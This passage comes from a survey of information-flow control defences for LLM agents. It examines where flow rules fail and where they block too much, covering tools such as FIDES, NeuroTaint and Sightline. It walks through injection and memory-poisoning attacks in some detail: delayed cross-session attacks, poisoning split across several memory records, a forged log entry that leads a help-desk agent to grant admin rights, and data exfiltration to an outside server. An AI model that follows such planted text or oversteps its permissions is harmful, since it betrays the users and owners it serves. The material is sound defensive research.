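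### Five premises for a guarantee

The basic rule is sufficient to prevent harmful outside influence on dangerous actions if five premises hold:

1. **All sources are known.** The system labels everything that an outsider could have written as untrusted when it enters.
2. **All edges are in the graph.** Wherever one piece of data or one decision can influence another, the graph has an edge and the label follows it.
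3. **Labels survive storage.** Data that comes back from a persistent store has a label at least as strict as when the system saved it.
4. **The check is reliable.** It lets something through only if the outside influence on it is harmless.
5. **The list of dangerous actions is complete.** The system applies the rule before every action that could do harm.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that an outsider's text harmfully influenced an action that happened. The text received an untrusted label on entry (premise 1). The label followed the influence through every model call and agent, since a join never produces a less strict label than its inputs (premise 2), and it came back out of any store on the way (premise 3). No check removed the label while the influence was still harmful (premise 4), so it was still there when the agent requested the action. The system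 then applied the rule and blocked the action (premise 5), which contradicts the assumption that it happened.

The argument doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection, and it holds for a path of any length and any delay. Its conclusion does depend on the premises, and most of the tests above supplied at least one of them in advance. Costa and colleagues guaranteed premise 1 by taking their list of untrusted fields from the benchmark. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assumes that outsiders can't write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations doesn't qualify as one. It also assumes that a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, and names memory carried across sessions as a case where this fails.

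FORGE's guarantee holds only if its monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect (part of premise 5) and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate (much of premises 1 to 3). Extra edges don't weaken the guarantee because they can only cause more blocking, but a missing edge could hide an attack.

There is especially little evidence on premises 2 and 3 together. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what happens inside agents, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, none of which tests the complete chain of origin from the incoming data to the final result. The collection is not exhaustive, but it includes AgentDojo, which most of the figures above are based on.

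For premise 4, an engineer can at least estimate how often a check fails. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this for an agent that removes sensitive details from a file, merges it with another and sends the result to a supplier. The paper uses the removal tool's past failures to estimate the probability that it misses something. It adds this probability to the graph and calculates the risk that sensitive data gets out, so the guarantee becomes a probability. However, past failures are a poor guide if an attacker can write text to get past the check.

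Someone also has to decide which checks may lower a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation or code from an authenticated author could justify a less strict label. An authorised policy must permit any exception, and enforcement must continue afterwards. Otherwise the agent could remove its own restrictions by declaring a text trustworthy.

Even if all five premises hold, the agent may still do the wrong thing. A trusted colleague can give a wrong address, and a model can make a mistake without anyone influencing it. The agent may also not be useful, since a monitor that refuses every action satisfies the rule.

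## What flow rules miss

If all five premises hold, an outsider's text can't harmfully influence a dangerous action. An attack that gets through must therefore have broken at least one of them. The hard cases break different premises:

| Hard case | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| Outside text enters through a source the owner trusts | 1 (all sources are known) |
| A model rewrites the text until no words survive | 2 (all edges are in the graph), if the system tracks wording |
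| The text changes which action the agent takes but doesn't appear in it | 2, if the system tracks only copied data |
| The text travels through a channel that nobody recorded | 2 |
| The session ends between the source and the sink | 3 (labels survive storage) |
| Several records are harmless alone but harmful together | 4 (the check is reliable), if the check looks at one record at a time |
| A false fact leads to an action the agent is allowed to take | 5 (the list of dangerous actions is complete), or 4 |

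The conditions matter, because the same attack can defeat one design and fail against another.

### Rewording and implicit influence

Suppose an agent reads a web page in French and writes an English report about it. A system that searches the report for the page's words finds none, so it records no edge and the report gets no label. FIDES avoids this mistake because its labels don't depend on wording, so a translation is just as untrusted as the original.

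Implicit influence leaves even less text to match. If an email says that a meeting is off, an agent might delete the calendar entry with a command that contains only the entry's number. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful case, built on AutoGen. The agent normally passes its search results to a tool that runs code, but a poisoned result makes it send them to an outside server instead. The example is imperfect because the server's address appears in both the search result and the call, so text matching would catch it.

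FIDES covers implicit influence on actions better than implicit leaks of secrets. It labels both the decision to call a tool and the call's arguments, so it would treat the calendar deletion as untrusted. Its guarantee for secrets, however, covers only direct flows of data. If an agent books a hotel only when a confidential message approves the trip, anyone who sees the booking learns that the message approved it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would essentially forbid publicly visible actions once the agent might have read a secret. They also exclude leaks through timing or the length of network packets.

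### Missing edges and misplaced trust

A label can't follow text through a channel that is missing from the graph. The build cache in the Cline case could easily have been left out. Memory software could also hide an edge. If it links related records, a search might return a harmless fact together with a linked record that didn't match the search. A log that lists only the matches would omit the edge from that linked record.

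Premise 1 fails when the owner trusts a source that outsiders can influence. For example, a company might trust its own knowledge base, but an employee may have pasted a customer's message into it. Better tracking doesn't help, because the text never gets a label.

### When the session ends

*MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. Costa and colleagues' formal model labels stored data but describes only a single run. A later run inherits the labels only if the developer saves them with the data.

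Losing the label is especially harmful because the saved text may also look more innocent than the original. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how saving can remove both the suspicious wording and the sign that the text came from an untrusted source, while the part that triggers an action survives. Its remedy is for the platform, not the model, to keep a record of each memory's source, trust level and history of changes. Saving a text must never increase its authority. In the notation of labels, if a memory $m$ derives from the texts $d_1, \dots, d_n$, then

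$$\ell(d_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(d_n) \sqsubseteq \ell(m).$$

*MemLineage* applies a similar principle by attaching the label to the memory entry, so the label persists through every later session. A developer could run FIDES on top of this, using FIDES to control each run and *MemLineage* to carry the labels between runs.

Rules that forbid combinations of abilities or actions have a different problem with sessions. Let $F$ be a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, private data and outgoing messages, and let $H_i$ be the set of these properties that the agent has had in session $i$. The rule requires

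$$F \not\subseteq H_i \quad \text{for every session } i,$$

but a delayed attack can succeed when

$$F \subseteq H_1 \cup H_2.$$

In the invoice example, suppose the firm removes the mail tool while the agent reads the inbox on Monday. Session 1 then has untrusted input and private data, and session 2 has private data and outgoing messages. Neither session has all three properties, but memory connects them. Adding more forbidden combinations wouldn't help, because the system would still check them against only one session's history at a time.

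Meta states that its Rule of Two applies only within a session, and Muruaga explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot operate across sessions. The invoice attack therefore shows that Muruaga's theorem about forbidden combinations doesn't apply to agents with a shared memory, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) makes the count harder to evade within a session. Once an agent has had access to untrusted input, the session keeps that property even after the access ends. Subagents inherit it, and the agent can't shed it by requesting a new session. But the design assumes that the system discards the context, memory and caches when a session ends, and the design can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated party.

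Taken literally, this assumption means that an agent with permanent memory never finishes its session. After the first email from a stranger, it would always count as having untrusted input, so the rule would permanently bar it from combining private data with outgoing mail. Labeling individual records is more precise because the restriction then applies only when the agent retrieves something an outsider influenced.

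### Records that are harmful only together

*MemPoison* tested attacks that spread a harmful message over several memory records. Each record is plausible on its own. One might mention that a new system exists and another might give its address, and only the combination misleads the agent. The study compared these attacks with ones that use a single openly harmful record. The table shows how often each kind changed the agent's behaviour as the attacker intended, averaged over ten models:

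| Defence | One openly harmful record | Several plausible records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% |
| Retrieval that favours reliable sources | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% |

Checking records before saving them works well when one record contains the whole attack. Changing the retrieval step hardly helps against those attacks, but it is the most effective single defence shown against attacks that need several records, probably because leaving out one record can stop the attack. With checks before saving, 38.6% of the multi-record attacks got their records into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve all of them. When the agent did retrieve them together, 83.6% of the attacks took effect.

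These defences are filters rather than flow rules. A flow rule wouldn't need to recognise the combination, because it would label every outsider's record as untrusted, along with anything the model wrote after reading one. Premise 4 fails if an approved check removes the labels one record at a time, because two records that pass separately may still be unsafe together. The check is therefore better placed just before the action, where it can examine the combined result.

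*MemPoison* also measures how records interact by removing them and comparing the agent's responses. If $\Delta_i$ is the change from removing record $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change from removing records $i$ and $j$ together, the interaction is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

Suppose a change of 1 means the harmful response disappears. If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the two records are copies of each other, only removing both stops the attack, so $\Omega = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. An investigator who removes records one at a time would miss the cause in the second case.

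### False facts and permitted actions

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent that investigates why a user named Bob can't log in. An entry in the support log, sent from an outside address, falsely states that Bob is a verified administrator and should get extra rights for a test. The agent grants the rights and saves a note that Bob has them. In a later session, the agent trusts Bob's requests more because of the note.

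The paper describes memory poisoning as something information-flow control was designed to catch. A flow rule would block the change if the log entry were labeled untrusted and granting rights were listed as a dangerous action. But the owner may have left granting rights off the list because managing accounts is part of the agent's job, and then premise 5 fails. If the action is on the list but the check only tests whether the agent has permission to take it, premise 4 fails.

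FIDES can restrict the agent to a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text, but one wrong answer about whether Bob is an administrator is still enough to cause the harm.

Checking a fact in memory works only if the agent does it before acting on that fact. Before the agent grants Bob administrator rights, the company's directory would show that he isn't an administrator. Afterwards, the directory would confirm the note in memory, because the agent has made it true. In a later session, the agent could check the note against the directory and still treat Bob as an administrator. This weakness is serious because false facts were the most successful kind of attack in Xie and colleagues' tests of stored injection.

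### Tracing influence with NeuroTaint

An investigator can try to reconstruct influence that the rules missed. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that examines the log of an agent's work and looks for paths from untrusted sources to dangerous actions. They distinguish three classes of flow:

- **Explicit content propagation:** content from the source appears in the action's arguments, possibly reworded.
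- **Implicit control influence:** the source affects whether or how the agent acts, but its content doesn't appear in the arguments.
- **Asynchronous provenance reuse:** the source and the action are in different sessions, or a persistent store lies between them.

A flow across sessions can also be explicit or implicit. The invoice attack, which runs across sessions, is explicit because the outsider's address ends up in the recipient field.

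NeuroTaint keeps a provenance graph of the agent's tool calls. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with it. It writes the whole graph to disk at the end of each session and loads it at the start of the next. If the agent retrieves the saved text days later, NeuroTaint restores the original label, as premise 3 requires.

Retrieving a labelled memory doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. NeuroTaint waits for a dangerous action and then checks whether content from any connected source appears in it. It tries four methods, from the most exact to the most general:

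1. **Hidden marker:** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to outside text when the text arrives. If the code appears in the action, the match is practically certain. This doesn't work for live web pages that the tool can't modify.
2. **Wording:** it looks for the longest sequence that the source $s$ and an argument $a$ have in common, in the same order but possibly with gaps.
3. **Meaning:** another model turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and NeuroTaint compares the lists.
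4. **Meaning of fragments:** it divides a long source into pieces and compares each piece with the action, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

For wording, the score is

$$\sigma = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(s,a)|}{\min(|s|,|a|)},$$

where LCS stands for longest common subsequence. The outsider's address appears in full in both the Monday email and the October recipient field, so the score there is 1. The threshold is only 0.15, because arguments are often short and even a small overlap can be informative.

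If none of these methods finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a message that the search found nothing, and checks whether the agent would have taken the same action. If not, it reports the source as an influence. In the calendar example, without the email, the agent would have had no reason to delete the entry.

A language model answers the question, though, using the published prompt to predict what the agent would do. This takes less compute than running the agent again, but both the answer and its confidence score are only judgements. The test also removes just one source at a time. If an outsider sent the same false claim in two emails, removing either one would leave the other, and the test could clear both.

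NeuroTaint audits the agent's work afterwards and doesn't block anything. In the invoice example, it could raise an alarm only after the stranger had received the October invoice, but it could still help the firm find the email and the false preference before the November invoice goes out. The saved labels also need protection, since someone who can change them can hide a path. *MemLineage* notes that NeuroTaint doesn't secure its labels cryptographically.

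### The TaintBench results

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Content from the source reaches or influences the action in 200 scenarios but not in the other 200, even though the source and the action may both be present. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline based on FIDES.

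They report three standard measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that the tool finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

$TP$ is the number of real flows the tool detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of real flows it missed. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms, of which 187 were correct, a precision of 92.1%.

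The baseline flagged nothing at all on four frameworks: Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern. The last column leaves those out:

| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline | FIDES baseline without the four frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flows detected | 187 of 200 | 108 of 200 | 108 of 160 |
| Misses | 13 | 92 | 52 |
| False alarms | 16 | 106 | 106 |
| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
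| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 | 0.675 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 | 0.578 |

The baseline flagged nothing on four frameworks, which looks more like a problem with connecting it to them than a weakness in the idea behind FIDES. Leaving those frameworks out raises recall to 67.5%, but the baseline still does badly. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than the baseline's F1 in either column.

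The baseline is also much simpler than FIDES. It mostly checks whether a known path leads from a source to a sink, while FIDES labels the model's whole context and can hide untrusted text from the planning model. TaintBench therefore doesn't show how many attacks FIDES would let through. Blocking a harmless flow also isn't necessarily a mistake by FIDES's standards, because FIDES is designed to prevent untrusted influence, including influence that nobody can prove.

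The results for individual types of scenario are more informative than the overall scores:

| Type of scenario | Cases | Is there a real flow? | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | 30 | Yes | 30 | 29 |
| Repeated rewording | 42 | Yes | 35 | 31 |
| Implicit influence | 40 | Yes | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | Yes | 28 | 5 |
| Trusted or unlabelled sources | 10 | Yes | 10 | 1 |
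| Source and sink present, but unconnected | 140 | No | 1 | 94 |
| Same topic, but no flow | 14 | No | 14 | 9 |

The baseline holds up fairly well against rewording because its rules depend on the path data takes, not on the words. It fails mainly when the path crosses sessions or starts at an unlabelled source, as expected from premises 3 and 1. Saving the provenance graph clearly helps with flows across sessions.

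Cai and colleagues classify all 30 flows across sessions or agents as explicit. The benchmark therefore doesn't seem to test cases where a memory changes which action the agent chooses but its content doesn't appear in that action. This is probably the hardest kind of delayed influence to trace.

Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated rewording, three involved implicit influence, and two involved flows across sessions or agents. The last was a borderline case for matching by meaning. NeuroTaint missed the most flows on the memory product Mem0, where it found seven of ten.

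Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios where the action only shared a topic with the source. It flagged every scenario of this kind. Such overlap could occur constantly in an office, for example when an agent reads a newsletter about tax and later writes to a client about tax. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been like this, and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 65%.

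A second model can review the alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini both removed all 16 false alarms, but Claude also dismissed 8 of the 187 real flows, and GPT-4.1 mini dismissed 61. Both models classified whether each action was unsafe, not whether a flow existed, so these results measure the combined system rather than NeuroTaint's tracing.

The comparison also favours NeuroTaint because the same team designed the tool and the benchmark. Some groups of scenarios correspond directly to its detection methods, including 15 that depend on the hidden marker. Cai and colleagues finalised the labels before comparing the tools, and two of them reviewed all 400 scenario templates. This makes it less likely that they adjusted the labels to suit NeuroTaint, but they could still have chosen scenarios it handles well.

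The two systems nearly tie on InjecAgent, an older benchmark from other researchers. NeuroTaint has an F1 of 0.994 on the basic version and 1.000 on the enhanced one, compared with 0.993 and 0.999 for the baseline. Both score 0.760 on a selection from ToolEmu, another benchmark. These benchmarks score whether an action was unsafe, not whether the source influenced it, so the results don't contradict the one from TaintBench. They do suggest that tracing the exact influence adds little when nearly every path from a source to a sink is an attack.

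NeuroTaint's recall on TaintBench also depends on the agent, falling to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model may refuse the suspicious action, but the benchmark still counts the scenario as a real flow. The lower figure therefore includes attacks that never happened as well as those NeuroTaint missed.

### Estimating which inputs shaped an output

NeuroTaint works from the log, but anyone who can run an open model can also examine what happens inside the model. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this access to estimate which parts of a prompt affected the output. A label-based system could then drop the labels of inputs that had no effect, whereas FIDES would keep them all.

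Sightline uses attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information from one position in a text to another. For one part of the model, called an attention head, let $a_{ti}$ be the weight that output position $t$ gives to input position $i$. The amount that the output reads from a passage $S$ is

$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to a passage can affect the output only through attention to that passage, so the change has no effect if no later position attends to it. But attention normally gives every passage at least a little weight, and they construct a case in which changing a passage reverses the output even though its attention weight is about two billionths. A passage can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the output.

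Attention alone therefore can't show which inputs the model really used. Sightline uses a classifier that learned from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then sets a threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real flows on average. For example, with 999 calibration examples of real flows, each from a different group of programs, and a permitted miss rate of 1%, Sightline uses the tenth-lowest score as its threshold and drops only the inputs that score below it.

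Sightline handles duplicates much better than tests that remove one passage at a time. When the prompt contained two extra copies of the relevant text, a removal test ranked that text above irrelevant text only 54% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, where chance is 50%. Sightline did so at least 99% of the time. NeuroTaint's test for implicit influence also relies on removal, so it probably has the same weakness.

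Sightline missed about 1% of real flows on model calls from 2,103 groups of related programs that it hadn't seen in training. It correctly dropped 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no effect, depending on the model. Each call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds to analyse. This is fast enough to run before each action, so a rule could use the result to block the action. If the model is closed, an open model can read the same prompt and output instead, with nearly the same accuracy.

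Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on attacks from AgentDojo, with the permitted miss rate set to 5%. Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and a rule based on the remaining labels stopped all 34 attack calls. This is encouraging, but 34 calls are too few to rule out a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

The guarantee also assumes that new model calls resemble the ones used for calibration, but an attacker can choose unusual text. The AgentDojo attacks are older than Sightline, so the test doesn't show how well Sightline handles attackers who know about it. A rule that relies on Sightline replaces the certainty of premise 2 with an average miss rate.

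On a multi-step path, the misses add up. If each model call independently loses a needed label with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the label survives $n$ calls is

$$(1-\alpha)^n.$$

At a miss rate of 1% per call, the label survives ten calls about 90% of the time. At 5%, the rate used in the AgentDojo test, it survives about 60% of the time. These figures assume that misses are independent, which may not be true in practice, but a miss rate that seems low for one call can be too high for a long job.

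## What flow rules block needlessly

A rule that blocks every action an outsider might have influenced also blocks many harmless ones. When an agent combines data, the result takes the strictest label involved, so restrictive labels spread to more and more data and agents, which is called label creep. Web analysts had a similar problem with tools that treated everything in a database as tainted.

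### A lunch order

Suppose a small firm has an office agent that handles mail and an accounts agent that handles money. The user asks them to order Friday lunch for all the staff. Only the payroll file lists everyone, and it is confidential. Considering only secrecy, the four tool calls get these labels:

| Call | Agent | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | Reads the caterer's menu | Public |
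| 2 | Accounts | Reads the payroll file to count the staff | Secret |
| 3 | Accounts | Looks up the sales tax on food | Secret |
| 4 | Office | Emails the caterer an order for 12 lunches | Secret |

The tax rate is public, but the accounts agent has already read the payroll file, so its search query could contain somebody's salary. The office agent gets the number 12 from the accounts agent, so its context becomes secret too. The caterer isn't allowed to read payroll data, so the rule blocks the order. Three of the four calls (75%) are marked. If the accounts agent had looked up the tax rate before opening the payroll file, the share would have been 50%.

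Memory makes this worse. Suppose the office agent then saves a note that the caterer needs orders by Wednesday. The note gets the secret label because the agent's context was secret at the time. The next week, both agents load the note at the start of a new four-call task that has nothing to do with payroll, so all four calls are marked. Across the two sessions, seven of the eight calls are marked, although only one read anything confidential. Any new notes also get the label, so deleting the original wouldn't stop the spread. But erasing labels between sessions could let delayed injections through.

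### How the links between agents matter

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep to find out how much a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. They define utility loss for a task $\tau$ and a network of agents $G$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau,G) = \frac{\text{marked tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}.$$

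Some loss is unavoidable under these rules, so they also compare each network with an ideal one, $G_{\min}$, which directly links the agents that need each other's results and has no other links:

$$\text{excess utility loss} = \mathcal{L}(\tau,G) - \mathcal{L}(\tau,G_{\min}).$$

Suppose the firm adds a web agent, which updates the opening hours on the website after the lunch order. If the accounts agent can send the headcount directly to the office agent, three of the five calls are marked (60%). If the headcount has to pass through the web agent, that agent's context becomes secret too, and four of the five calls are marked (80%). The excess utility loss is 20 percentage points.

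Gregory and colleagues ran the simulation without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, where some calls needed the results of others, and distributed the calls among the agents. They compared ten topologies, or patterns of links: the ideal network, a mesh that links every pair of agents, a star with an orchestrator in the middle, a ring, a hierarchy, and five random networks. Agents kept their labels throughout a task, and nothing could lower a label.

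With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about 5 percentage points more utility than the ideal network, the hierarchy about 4 and the ring about 3. The mesh did as well as the ideal network. Adding links reduces label creep because a message can go directly to the agent that needs it, without marking others along the way. Across only nine topologies, the rank correlation between utility loss and density (the share of possible links that exist) was −0.96. Denser networks therefore consistently did better, but a rank correlation doesn't show by how much.

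Using more agents also reduced the loss, since each has a separate context. But a mesh of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ links, so going from 5 agents to 20 increases the links to monitor from 10 to 190. A sparser network may be a reasonable compromise, since one kind of random network in the study came close to the mesh's performance with about 70% fewer links on average.

Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents lowered the loss in every topology, but it increased the excess loss in the less connected ones because the loss fell even more in the ideal network. The lunch example shows why grouping helps. If the office agent looked up the tax rate before receiving the headcount, only two of the four calls would be marked.

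The simulation can't show how much useful work a real system would lose. A marked call isn't necessarily blocked. In the lunch example, three calls are marked but only the email fails, although the lunch can't be arranged without it. Real tasks also aren't random, and an agent might find another way to finish a job after the system blocks a call. The measure covers one task at a time, so it doesn't capture how labels build up in memory over many sessions.

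### The cost with real models

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) used real models to measure the drawbacks of labels that persist between requests. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. Their system saves the invoice with its label and shows the planning model only a description of the invoice. Before running a plan, it checks where every piece of data would go.

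On AgentDojo, turning on the flow checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. On the researchers' extended version, in which later requests reuse earlier results, the share fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Attacks succeeded in 0.0% and 0.2% of cases, respectively.

Tasks were lost mainly because the plans used outside data in consequential actions, which is often what the user wants. For example, paying a genuine invoice requires the supplier's account number, which comes from an outsider. Some of the loss may also come from the strict design, which gives the planning model no second attempt after the system rejects a plan.

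More precise tracking would help with the tax lookup, which didn't use the payroll data, but not with the headcount or the supplier's account number, where the action depends on the labelled data. In those cases, somebody has to decide that the particular use is acceptable.

### Passing on fewer labels

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, try to pass on only the labels of the inputs that mattered. Their method has four steps:

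1. The model answers a question using all the available documents.
2. The system looks for a subset with a less strict label that would have made the same answer nearly as likely.
3. The model answers again, using only that subset.
4. The system returns the new answer with the subset's label and discards the original answer.

For a prompt $x$, an original answer $y$ and documents $C$, a less strict label $L'$ is acceptable if

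$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{|L'}) \le \lambda.$$

Here $C_{|L'}$ contains only the documents with labels no stricter than $L'$, $U$ measures how well the model predicts the original answer, and $\lambda$ is the permitted loss.

The third step is essential for security. If the system wrongly discards an important document, the new answer may be worse, but the document can't influence its wording because the model didn't read it the second time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says the method gives up some soundness for usefulness, but that criticism better fits a system that removes labels and keeps the original answer, where one wrong judgement reopens the path from source to sink.

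The method still depends on correct initial labels. In the invoice example, an unlabeled false preference would stay in the supposedly trusted subset, and the stranger would get a copy.

A trusted source can also endorse an untrusted claim by repeating it. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of a university's IT administrator who confirms advice from an unknown website. The endorsement is useful when the administrator has checked the advice, but someone could accidentally endorse a stranger's text by passing it on unchecked.

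Of 40 constructed agent conversations, 20 had an unnecessarily strict label. The method corrected 17 of those with a small model and 19 with a larger one. It did less well on questions about pairs of news articles, one of them untrusted, where it corrected about 57% of such labels with the small model. In about 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it had discarded an article that the answer needed.

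The models were from the Llama 2 family, released in 2023, so newer ones may do better. The method also needs extra model calls. With only two labels the search is short, but if 14 documents all have different labels, there are 16,384 possible combinations. An attacker can make the method less useful by adding distracting text, so that the system can't find a good answer without the untrusted documents.

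### Fixed formats

Another remedy is to declassify data after checking its format. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent open a temporary branch to read untrusted material. The branch can return only values in a predefined format, such as a number within set limits or a choice from a fixed list. The system then discards the rest of the branch's context.

In their example, a support agent needs information from a public web page. The branch reads the page and returns a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. A hostile instruction on the page can't reach the main agent as text, so the main agent can still update internal databases afterwards.

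Kravchenko and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated office workflows. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of the tasks. This fell to 56.5% without the branches, and to 35.0% without the system's suggestions for what to do after a block. No attacks succeeded in any version, so the extra features let the agent complete more tasks with no measured loss of security. But the same team wrote both the workflows and the policies, so other companies may find it harder to write policies that fit their work.

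A value in the right format can still be false, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. A hostile page could make the branch report a minor problem as critical. In the invoice example, a field for an email address would accept the stranger's address. A closed list of customers would reject that address, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

Fixed formats can also leak secrets, though slowly. If the accounts agent may return only a whole number from 0 to 50, each answer has 51 possible values and can carry up to $\log_2 51 \approx 5.7$ bits of information. That is very little for one lunch order, but it can add up over many requests. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the system's owner decide whether to lower a label, even when a value fits the format.

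### Who may lower a label

An injected instruction shouldn't be able to trigger declassification. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this principle in a policy for sending messages to a Teams channel. If the agent's context is trusted, it may send a message even to people who weren't allowed to read the original data. If the context is untrusted, it may send the message only if everyone in the channel is already allowed to read the data. Otherwise, the user sees who would gain access and must approve the message.

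This avoids many needless questions, but it makes a missing label on a memory especially dangerous. If the false preference is in a context that appears trusted, a similar policy for email would let the agent send the invoice to the stranger. FIDES's stricter reader policy could still stop it.

How long an exception lasts also matters. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, an approval covers one exact call and doesn't change any labels, so a wrong approval causes one wrong action. But if someone removes the untrusted label from a false memory, every later session can treat that memory as trustworthy. To prevent unauthorized changes, *MemLineage* includes the trust label in each record's digital signature, so changing the label invalidates the signature.

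A second model can make these decisions faster than a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to review the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in a test. On attacks designed to get past it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer. These tests didn't cover declassification, but a model that approves exceptions to flow rules would presumably also make mistakes, and each wrong approval would allow a flow that the rules were meant to block.

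### How carefully people approve actions

A system can ask a person for approval instead of blocking an action, but people often don't read the requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may have overstated their care, so the real figures could be worse.

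Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

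Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects. Still, the decline within a session suggests that label creep is a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because a user who has already been asked about 50 harmless actions may be much less likely to notice a dangerous one.

Users can also respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, including 80 where the user had let the agent act without asking and 31 where the request didn't explain what the action would do.

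Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these actions, and those who worked with an automated reviewer allowed 46.1%.

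A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the system asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user might welcome an unrequested call to the airport. But the rules mostly postponed the decisions, and this group then approved more of the excessive actions than people without rules did.

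Better information seems to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers and 960 decisions. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. A hostile note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so the problem isn't visible in a request that shows only the last step.

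| What the person sees | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

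Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The summary may have helped further, but the difference from the full log was small enough to be due to chance. The better requests also took about twice as long to read as the short description, which makes it more important to ask only when necessary.

The summaries also depend on a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations, and the summaries can't warn people about the ones it misses. Even with correct information, people struggled with violations that depended on a connection across several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the full log and 7 of 30 with the summary.
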